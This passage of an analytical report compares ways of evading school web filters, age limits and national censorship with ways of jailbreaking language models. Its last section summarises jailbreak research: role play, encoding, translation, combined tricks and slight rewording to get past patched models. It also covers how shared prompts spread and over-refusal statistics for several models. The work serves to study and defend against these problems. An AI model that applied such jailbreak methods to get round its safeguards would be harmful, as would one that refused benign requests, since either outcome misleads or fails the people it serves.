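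Adult students give different reasons from children for using VPNs. For *Practicing Safe Browsing* (2020), Dutkowska-Zuk, Hounsel and colleagues interviewed 32 VPN users at an American university in 2018 and surveyed 349 the following year. Most used a VPN to get access to material, such as library resources or content blocked by a filter or restricted by country, and privacy came second. Some knowingly chose free services that might collect their browsing history. Many universities give students a VPN for library access, and the study left out anyone who had never used one, so its results are weak evidence about schoolchildren. They still give some reason to doubt the British surveys, in which privacy came first. BMG's online survey, for example, usually went first to a parent, who answered some questions and then passed the device to the child, which made "privacy" a safer answer than "games".

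### Blocked homework as a motive

In the 2023–24 school year, 68% of the American students and 71% of the teachers in CDT's survey said a filter had blocked something students needed for an assignment. Nearly a quarter of the students said this had happened six times or more. In the previous edition of the survey, almost three in four students thought filters made assignments harder (Education Week, 2023). When CDT announced the next edition, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), it listed AI, deepfakes and monitoring among the topics, but not filtering.

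A student who cannot open a source for an essay will probably ask a friend for a proxy, which will also open games. Securly's *Why Students Bypass School Web Filters* lists frustration with overblocking among the motives and says that such students often feel justified. This is a little more credible than most vendors' statements, because a company that sells filters gains nothing by admitting that filters provoke evasion, but Securly gives no data.

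By CDT's figures, 68% of students met a block on schoolwork and 62% used a workaround, so at least 30% must have done both. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 42%. CDT has not published the actual overlap. Even a high one would be weak evidence that blocks lead students to use workarounds, because students who spend more time on school computers have more chances to meet a block and to get round one. A district could learn more by approving teachers' requests to unblock pages within an hour at half its schools, then comparing proxy traffic between the two halves.

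Students' behavior once they are past the filter suggests that overblocking is not their main motive. The students in Los Angeles wanted Facebook and music, and the shared documents contain games. Schools block these deliberately, and students disagree with the rule. In CDT's survey, 73% of teachers said their school blocked social media, but only 35% of students thought schools should. About four in five students agreed with blocking explicit material. A more accurate filter would therefore remove a respectable excuse for passing links around, but students would want games and chat as much as before.

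Nancy Willard, who once said a filter would last two minutes on an unsupervised computer, still regards filters as a "technical, quick-fix solution". In The Markup's *Online censorship in schools leaves teachers in the lurch too* (2024), she argues that they either fail or leave students without the self-control they will need as adults, when nobody filters their internet.

Some students respond to overblocking by avoiding the school's computers. Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in northern California, told The Markup about a Spanish lesson in which every Telemundo link the teacher had chosen led to a picture of a padlock. She now does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. She isn't evading the filter, and the school could tell from its logs only that she uses her Chromebook less. Students need a second computer to do this, and Catherine Ross, a law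 professor quoted in The Markup's *Schools were just supposed to block porn* (2024), objects that those whose only access is through the school get a different education from the rest.

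## Whether filters and age limits change what young people see, 2017 to 2026

To learn whether filters reduce young people's exposure to forbidden material, researchers have had to ask them what they have seen and compare those with filters to those without. School logs don't measure this exposure, and neither does the 95% block rate that a US court accepted in 2007.

### Children in filtered homes

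Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute have published the best-known comparisons. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017) used Ofcom's spring 2015 interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. The adults said whether they used the filter that came with their home broadband. The children said whether any of seven unpleasant things had happened to them online in the past year, and 14.5% reported at least one. Przybylski and Nash had expected children in filtered homes to report fewer of these experiences, but found no evidence that they did.

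The test was poorly suited to detecting a benefit from filters. The seven experiences included someone using the child's password, impersonating the child or cheating the child out of money, which a web filter can do little to prevent. Only 2% of the children, about ten of them, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. Of the 392 parents who knew whether they had a filter, 115 had one. With numbers this small, a filter that halved the risk of seeing something sexual would have spared about one child in the sample.

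Forty-nine of the children said they knew how to switch a filter off, but that knowledge made no measurable difference to how well filters worked. This is only weak evidence that evasion is harmless, because filters did not measurably protect the other children either, and probably only about a dozen of the 49 had a filter at home.

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), by Przybylski and Nash, looks only at sexual images, which filters are meant to block. The first of its two studies used a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 in 25 countries, with usable answers from 13,176 children and their parents. The researchers measured any benefit by the number of households that would have to use a filter to spare one child from exposure. They adapted this from medicine, where the measure is the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit.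 It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between children with and without filters at home. For nudity, that is 1 ÷ (0.173 − 0.116), or about 17 households.

| What the child had seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Households per child spared | The same for a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 6 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 8 |
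| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 27 |

Przybylski and Nash wanted fewer than ten households to have to filter for each child spared, and concluded that the protection was too small to matter in practice. No filter could have met that standard for violent pornography, because 27 households would have had to filter for each child spared even if no child in a filtered home had seen any. The same data look much better for filters in relative terms. In every row of the table, children in filtered homes were about a third less likely to have seen the material than children in unfiltered homes.

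But filters may not have caused that difference. Parents filter more for younger children, who see less pornography anyway. In the 2010 survey, 29% of 11-year-olds had a filter at home, compared with 15% of 16-year-olds, while the share who had seen any of the four kinds of image rose from 7.5% to 35.4% between those ages. If filters did nothing and each year group were the same size, these age differences alone would make exposure about 3 percentage points lower in filtered homes. The actual gap was 6.7 points, so age could explain nearly half of it. Parents who install filters may also set stricter rules or keep the computer in the living room, which could explain some of the rest.

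The second study was more rigorous because the researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers, at a time when new broadband customers got a filter by default. In filtered homes, 39.4% of the teenagers had seen sexual images in the past six months, compared with 39.1% in unfiltered homes.

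With about 470 teenagers in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 6 points in favour of filters to about 6 points against them. A benefit of 6 points would be nearly as large as the whole gap in 2010, so Przybylski and Nash went too far in taking this result as evidence that filters are "entirely ineffective".

Teenagers in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography than those in other homes (13.6% against 7.0%). It is hard to see how a filter could cause that, but a parent who finds something alarming on a child's phone might well switch one on afterwards. A survey that questions each family once cannot show whether the filter led to the exposure or the exposure led to the filter, and both papers call for trials that assign filters to households at random.

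The surveys are better evidence of how much exposure remains than of how much the filters stopped. About two in five of the surveyed British teenagers with a filter had still seen sexual images within six months. Some of those images would have been in films or health material that a filter may rightly allow, and the teenagers probably saw others on someone else's phone.

### Australia's limit on social media accounts

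Age limits put the safeguard on the platform instead of in the home. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms covered by the law, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

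The companies reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and another 300,000 by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or belonged to other people. Like a filter's total of blocked requests, the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many children the ban affected.

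eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of its official evaluation, counts children. It covers 803 of them, aged 10 to 15, who answered a survey just before the law took effect and again in March or April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

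Following the same children avoids the main problem with the 2010 filter survey, where one group was younger than the other. But there was no comparison group of children not covered by the law. Because children tend to open accounts as they grow older, the share with accounts might have risen without the ban, so the ban's true effect may be somewhat more than ten points.

Of every 100 children in the sample, 37 had an account in both surveys, and five had one only in the second. Another 13 lost all their accounts. Ten of those kept using a restricted platform without an account, and three stopped. The law restricts accounts, and anyone can still watch many YouTube videos without logging in, so continued use doesn't in itself mean the law failed. One child complained of being able to "only view as a guest, which is limited". Still, children reported using social media as often as before,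 and the share who used messaging apps daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%.

Children who still had an account gave these reasons, and could give more than one.

| Reason | Share of 357 children | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% | Safeguard never applied |
| Account gave their age as 16 or over | 37.1% | Evasion, perhaps years earlier |
| Platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% | Classifier error |
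| Got round the check by some other method | 12.0% | Evasion |
| Parent helped them get round it | 10.9% | Evasion |
| Opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | Evasion |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% | Evasion |
| Platform left the account open after a parent reported it | 4.1% | Safeguard not applied |
| Platform restored the account on appeal | 2.5% | Error on review |

Half of these children had no check to evade. Many of the 37.1% may not have reacted to the new law either, because most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, and a child who had entered a false birth year at ten could leave it unchanged. About 26 children, or 3% of the whole sample, used a VPN, which is close to the share of British children who use one to get past network blocks. One parent said her daughter's accounts had stayed open even though she had given her real date of birth.

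eSafety is investigating five of the platforms, so it has an interest in blaming them rather than the design of the law. Its academic partner agrees with it, though: Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* picks out the 50.2% as the number to remember, because it is about platforms and not children. An independent study found much the same pattern. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed adolescents before the law and three months after it. More than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The age check they most often met was a request to state their own age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and only 2% to 3% a VPN or proxy.

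Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded to that study by saying that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). He is right, but stronger defences against evasion would not affect children whose platforms never checked their age. Weak checks also make evasion almost effortless. EducationHQ, citing eSafety's March update, reported that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. If a check wrongly passed one in five attempts, and the attempts were independent, about two in three children would pass within five tries.

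The study by Barnes and colleagues provides much weaker evidence of the law's effect. They compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, on the reasonable assumption that the ban was almost the only difference between the groups. But only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included in the comparison of daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 90 points either way, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. In the full sample of 408, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 or over. This may indicate some effect, but the older group was small and the participants were volunteers.

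The Australian studies mostly show that a ban without working age checks has little effect. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, drew a broader conclusion in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, saying that they all show that "a simple ban is ineffective". eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy can achieve its aims. It scheduled another survey for June and July 2026, but EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) still reported the three-month figures on 25 October.

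### Small obstacles after American age-check laws

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require age checks on pornography sites. Three years later, 25 states had such laws in force, and 16 explicitly required sites to accept or demand government identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). In states with these laws, Pornhub, the largest site, either checked visitors' ages or blocked everyone. Its main rival, XVideos, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws, so anyone unwilling to show identification could easily use it instead.

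In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google's data on how often people in each state search for a term to measure how searches changed after age-verification laws took effect. For each state with a law, they used states without one to estimate how searches would have changed without it. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than that estimate, searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The 2026 journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, gives the same figures.

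Searches for Pornhub fell by more than searches for XVideos rose, because people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often. If there were 400 searches for the two sites before a law, about 300 would be for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos. After the law, Pornhub would lose 153 and XVideos would gain 48, leaving 295, a fall of about 26%. The gain at XVideos would offset less than a third of Pornhub's loss. Some of the other lost searches probably went to other sites, since these two had only about 40% of the market and searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3%. But Lang and colleagues think a net reduction is likely, even though free alternatives were easy to reach.

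Pornhub had withdrawn from most of these states, so the measurements there reflected the site's departure rather than the effect of an age check. The exception was Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open and visitors could use a system that disclosed only that they were over 18. Searches for Pornhub there fell by 35.4 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the average of 33.8 points across all the states. A check that most adults could have passed therefore reduced searches about as much as a complete block. Inconvenience may not fully explain this, since people may also have distrusted any system that connected their identity to a pornography site.

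VPN searches rose sharply at first and then faded, with more than half of the three-month increase coming in the first month. The fall in Pornhub searches was spread fairly evenly over the period. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so the later decline in searches doesn't show that people stopped using VPNs. Google's data also don't include ages, so the fall in Pornhub searches could have come entirely from adults rather than the minors the laws are meant to protect.

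### Britain's VPN surge

Britain began requiring age checks on pornography sites on 25 July 2025. Barnes and colleagues cite reports that access to such sites then fell by 30% to 50%, and that VPN subscriptions rose in some cases by more than 1,000%. Some of the apparent fall in access is evasion, because a British visitor who uses a VPN can appear in the statistics as a visitor from another country.

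Very large percentage increases in VPN use are usually based on sign-ups at one company over a few days. Ofcom's *Online Nation* report for 2025 gives a better idea of the scale. About 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before age checks began. That number peaked at more than 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to around 900,000 by November. About two-thirds of the increase had disappeared within four months, but use remained well above its earlier level.

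These counts do not show that children drove the rise. Adults who wanted to watch pornography without proving their age had the same reason to install a VPN, and adults far outnumber teenagers. Childnet and BMG Research both surveyed British children after the checks began, so their totals include children who were already using VPNs before then. Settling the question would require surveys of the same children from before and after July 2025.

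### Two findings from China

China blocks far more of the internet than any school does, and economists and political scientists have studied the effects in detail. Two of their best-known results appear to conflict.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving a random selection of them free access to a tool for getting past national censorship. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Another group got the tool along with temporary encouragement, including paid quizzes whose answers were in foreign news reports. Many of these students began reading foreign news and continued after the encouragement stopped.

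When Chen and Yang removed the obstacle to uncensored news, most students still didn't go looking for it. They had grown up without it and had little idea of what they were missing. In such a population, a leaky filter can appear to work very well because few people test it. The study therefore doesn't show that a small obstacle is enough to keep people away, although it is sometimes taken as proof of this.

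William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's blocking of Instagram in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). The government blocked the app on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Millions of people in mainland China had been using it freely. Instagram activity from the mainland fell by roughly half, but a VPN app that had ranked below 1,000th in the Chinese iPhone charts jumped into the top ten almost overnight. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that the block led millions of people to acquire VPNs.

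Those people then also used their VPNs to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some began reading banned political pages on Wikipedia, though they had shown little interest in politics before. Blocking Instagram had therefore weakened the government's older blocks. A British teenager who installs a VPN for one site could find that it also gets past the filter at home. Italy's short block on ChatGPT in 2023 also led people to search for tools to get around it.

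### Habitual and casual users

The two Chinese studies are easier to reconcile when we compare what their users had lost. Instagram's users lost access to an app they opened every day, along with their photographs and friends on it, and they knew exactly what they were missing. The Beijing students had not recently lost access to anything. A sudden block gives habitual users a strong reason to learn a way around it, while a long-standing block mostly affects people who never formed the habit.

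Habitual and casual users can respond differently to the same block, so its apparent effect depends on whether one counts users or visits. Suppose that before a site introduces an age check, 200 people visit it ten times a week and 800 visit once a week. If 80% of the habitual users get round the check but only 5% of the casual ones do, the site keeps 160 habitual users and 40 casual ones.

| | Before | After | Fall |
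|---|---|---|---|
| People using the site | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Visits per week | 2,800 | 1,640 | 41% |

The check stopped four people in five, but most of the visits continued, and 200 people now knew how to evade it. The number of people stopped matters more if the aim is to keep children from stumbling on pornography, but if the worry is a smaller group who watch it every day, the check has mostly missed them.

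This also makes the low rate of VPN use in Australia a poor forecast. eSafety suggests that children seldom needed workarounds because keeping an account was so easy. The ban also came suddenly for teenagers with well-established habits, much as Instagram's block did. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the Australian adolescents surveyed intended to keep using social media after the ban, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*. If the platforms start checking everyone's age properly, the number of children with accounts should fall further and evasion should rise among those who keep them, perhaps with VPNs that also defeat other filters.

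Children who have never had an account may respond more like the Beijing students, but only if their friends don't have accounts either. In the first three months of the ban, the share of Australian children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. eSafety's surveys run until late 2027, but they follow children who were at least ten when the ban began, and many of them already had accounts. A better test would be to ask today's seven- and eight-year-olds the same questions when they are twelve.

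## Refusal training and shared jailbreak prompts, 2022 to 2026

A web filter or an age limit keeps users away from material that already exists elsewhere, but a language model writes a new answer each time, so its developer has no address to block. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it relied mainly on refusal training to stop the model from giving harmful answers, and within weeks users were sharing jailbreak prompts.

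### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At this stage it has not been trained to refuse requests. If a user types a request for a burglary plan, the model continues the text, and a plan is one likely continuation.

Developers then train the model on example conversations, each with a request and a good reply. Most teach the model to follow instructions, but some pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Each example changes the model's internal settings slightly to make that reply more likely. After enough examples, the model also refuses requests that resemble the harmful ones without matching any of them.

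In the next stage, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the standard formula, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a refusal scores two points more than a helpful answer to a harmful request, the predicted chance that a person prefers the refusal is about 88%.

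The language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people choosing between answers can also mark down refusals of harmless requests, which teaches the model when to answer as well as when to decline. In a variant that Anthropic published in December 2022, another AI model makes many of the comparisons using a short list of written principles.

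Later methods train the model to reason about a written policy. OpenAI described one such method, "deliberative alignment", in December 2024. A model is given the policy and a request, and writes out which rule applies before it answers. A second model picks the best examples, and developers train the model on those with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy. A model trained this way is more likely to apply a rule to wording that no trainer foresaw, but it can still misjudge a user who lies about the purpose of a request.

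### Aims that conflict, and training that covers too little

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two general causes of jailbreaks. The first is that a model's training objectives can conflict, because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Some jailbreaks set up a request so that a refusal would disobey an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Role play and strict demands about the form of the answer both work this way.

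A larger model would have the same conflict, Wei and colleagues argue, because it lies in what the training rewards. They point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. Roughly, its training maximised

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ set the weight of each term. The last two terms keep the model from forgetting how to write while it chases a high reward. But they also mean that a refusal has a cost whenever the earlier model would have found it an odd thing to write.

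The second cause is that safety training covers only part of what a model can do. A model learns many languages, codes and document formats from its original training text, but few of them appear in the refusal examples, so it may follow a harmful request written in an unusual form. People exploit this gap by disguising or encoding a request, or by translating it into a less common language.

Blocklists and refusal training are both incomplete, but a web filter's list falls behind because other people publish new pages, while refusal training can fall behind because the developer makes the model more capable. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of them and mostly failed to understand the rest. GPT-4, which was better at reading the encoding, answered 34%.

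Their main experiment used 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 3% | 0% |
| With a popular role-play prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| With the most effective combination of tricks | 94% | 84% |
| With at least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

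On a larger set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of requests to Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so these figures measure how often refusals failed, not how useful the answers would be to criminals.

Claude's zero for role play probably came from training against that trick. The training acted like a broad blocklist entry, because Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play prompts, while other kinds of tricks still worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits the second cause and argues that tricks a model resists individually can still succeed when combined.

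### Jailbreak prompts in the wild in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (2023) is the fullest early record of how ordinary users got hold of jailbreaks. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, identified mostly by users' labels.

Shen and colleagues compared the wording of each pair of prompts and sorted the prompts into 131 groups of similar texts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared prompts from such a group over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and seven sources over 208 days. The researchers think users kept sharing the prompts that worked and stopped sharing the others.

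Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once. The researchers conclude that most were amateurs, although some may have been passing on a prompt from elsewhere. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts there posted any of the prompts in the sample. As with school proxies, only one person needs to find a working trick for others to copy it.

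Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Proxy addresses spread faster through Bennett Haselton's mailing list, which sent each new one to thousands of subscribers at once. Some of the delay with prompts was deliberate. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites, and Discord users had asked others not to post the prompts publicly in case OpenAI noticed. Similarly, Welsh schools report that pupils now share proxies in invitation-only groups. The 23-day average may have soon become outdated, because from September 2023 about three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts came from websites, and several families started there.

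In principle, a developer has a big advantage over a filter vendor because it can change the model for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of schools to install an update. A company that watched Reddit and Discord could also have used those 23 days to prepare. Shen and colleagues put forbidden questions to three versions of GPT-3.5 to see what happened in practice.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with a shared prompt, on average | Answered with the best shared prompt |
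|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The figures for plain questions are high because the test followed OpenAI's usage policy, which also restricted legal and financial advice that the model usually gave. The March version answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when asked plainly and 52% when asked with a shared prompt.

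The June update hardly affected the shared prompts, and one of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. For people who copied prompts, a 23-day delay therefore mattered much less than the months that the prompts kept working.

The November update stopped most of the shared jailbreak prompts, but it seems to have worked much like a blocklist. The model answered as many forbidden questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt. When Shen and colleagues attached the blocked prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, it refused those too. The prompt's wording seems to have triggered the refusals, whatever the question. Slight rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been new training or a separate filter.

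### Keeping a detector up to date

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals can be months behind the latest jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small separate classifier, which is much cheaper to retrain, could keep up.

Piet's team assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023. The ordinary requests came from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, and the team checked and relabelled these by hand. To simulate the other 3,000, the team drew ten prompts a day at random from a set of 76 taken from JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on jailbreaks. Half the draws imitated novices by favouring prompts with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users by favouring prompts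 that were gaining votes fastest. The team then attached a different harmful question to nearly every jailbreak.

A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then tried retraining it every week on the new requests, using either labels people had given to all of them or the detector's own labels, which were treated as correct.

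| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, with false alarms held at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% |

Surprisingly, the detector improved when it was retrained on its own labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly. A new prompt usually looked enough like an old one for the previous week's detector to label it correctly, and the next version could then learn whatever was new about it. Retraining barely helped when the first human labels covered only a week and the detector was retrained monthly. It then caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

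The study's main limitation is that Piet and colleagues assumed attackers would not adapt to the detector, when adaptation was most of the problem for school filters. A blocked attacker would probably change the prompt until it got through. The detector would then label the successful version harmless and train on that mistake. The simulated data may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because each of the 76 prompts appears about 39 times on average, and recognising a prompt with a new question attached is easier than recognising a new prompt.

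Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second method, which examined a prompt's effect instead of its wording, caught 51% and 79%. When a model gave a harmful answer, the system separated the suspected jailbreak from the question and tried it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers covered at least five kinds of harm, it flagged the prompt. This method takes more computing and can detect a jailbreak only after it succeeds, but rephrasing alone can't defeat it.

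Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is a burden on a popular service. If a chatbot received ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 was a jailbreak, the best detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks but would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal has much the same causes as overblocking by a web filter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program but sounds violent. When developers train a model to refuse more of the harmful requests it receives, it may also start refusing harmless requests like this one, as a crude keyword filter would.

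Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the two standard tests are XSTest, which has 250 such requests written by hand, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000. The same paper found that small models refused more when the prompt put them in a criminal-law setting, and that references to legal authority unexpectedly increased refusals. A court clerk who explained why a question was legitimate could therefore be more likely to be refused than one who just asked it.

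The measured side effects of a jailbreak defence depend heavily on the test. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an experimental model refused 12% of XSTest requests without added defences, 21% with one defence and 28% with another. With either defence, it refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have thought that both defences caused almost no unnecessary refusals.

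*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. It found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated", meaning that leading models now do so well on them that the sets are of little use for telling good models apart.

Specialists can still face frequent refusals of benign requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biology prompts to two Anthropic models five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Twelve prompts are a small sample, and some of the refusals may have come from a separate filter instead of the model's training, but the results are still evidence that over-refusal remains a problem. Across the whole test, which also included prompts outside the benign group, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing under the standard wording, so it avoided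 over-refusal but was no better as a safeguard.

Anthropic's own figures are far lower. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*. Opus 4.5, released later that year, refused 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so comparisons are fairest between models in the same document. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It gives results for the models alone and on Anthropic's chat site, where each conversation begins with a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model.

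| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Same, on the chat site | Benign requests refused, model alone | Same, on the chat site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

In every row, the system prompt made the model both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, it raised safe handling by 4.9 percentage points and over-refusal by about a third of a point. This is a far better trade-off than schools got from the strictest filter settings in 2002.

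The trade-off looks worse when most sensitive requests are harmless. If one in 100 were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 wrongful refusals per 10,000 sensitive requests. That may still be worthwhile, because a user can often rephrase a harmless question after a refusal, but a harmful answer can't be taken back.

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Separate filters can add many more refusals. When the testing company Vals AI tried Fable 5 with its filters running, it recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

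### Copied prompts and skilled testers in 2026

The harmful requests in Anthropic's table did not include jailbreaks. When tested without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on them than its recent predecessors, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it graded strictly and that many of these answers discouraged drug use. The company has since upgraded the model, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

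These results are a poor guide to what happens when someone pastes in a jailbreak prompt from a forum. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 answered 42% of plain forbidden questions but only 10% of those with a well-known jailbreak attached, so adding a famous prompt can make an answer less likely. Popular role-play prompts that worked on GPT-4 had already failed on Claude v1.3. Prompts from 2023 are therefore probably close to useless against the leading models of 2026, whose developers have had three years to train against them.

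A newly posted prompt could do much better, and for people who copy prompts, the important figure is how long it keeps working. Developers' published tests of new models concentrate on plain requests and expert attackers, and don't measure how long a shared prompt lasts. Developers could work this out from their own traffic by recording when a shared prompt first appears and when it stops succeeding. Outsiders can't see that traffic, so Piet and colleagues had to simulate some of the traffic they used.

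Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its filters by having another AI model play a user who tries to steer a conversation towards something harmful over many turns. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, an earlier model, with some differences by subject. A separate audit found that Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, a weakness that a patient user can exploit without technical skill.

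Skilled outside testers, most of them under contract to Anthropic, attacked Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity filters switched on, so their results describe the whole system and can't show how much the trained refusals contributed. The firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic had reached a similar verdict on the previous version, Fable 5, calling its cybersecurity safeguards ["extremely difficult (though not impossible)"]

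 to break in that model's own system card.

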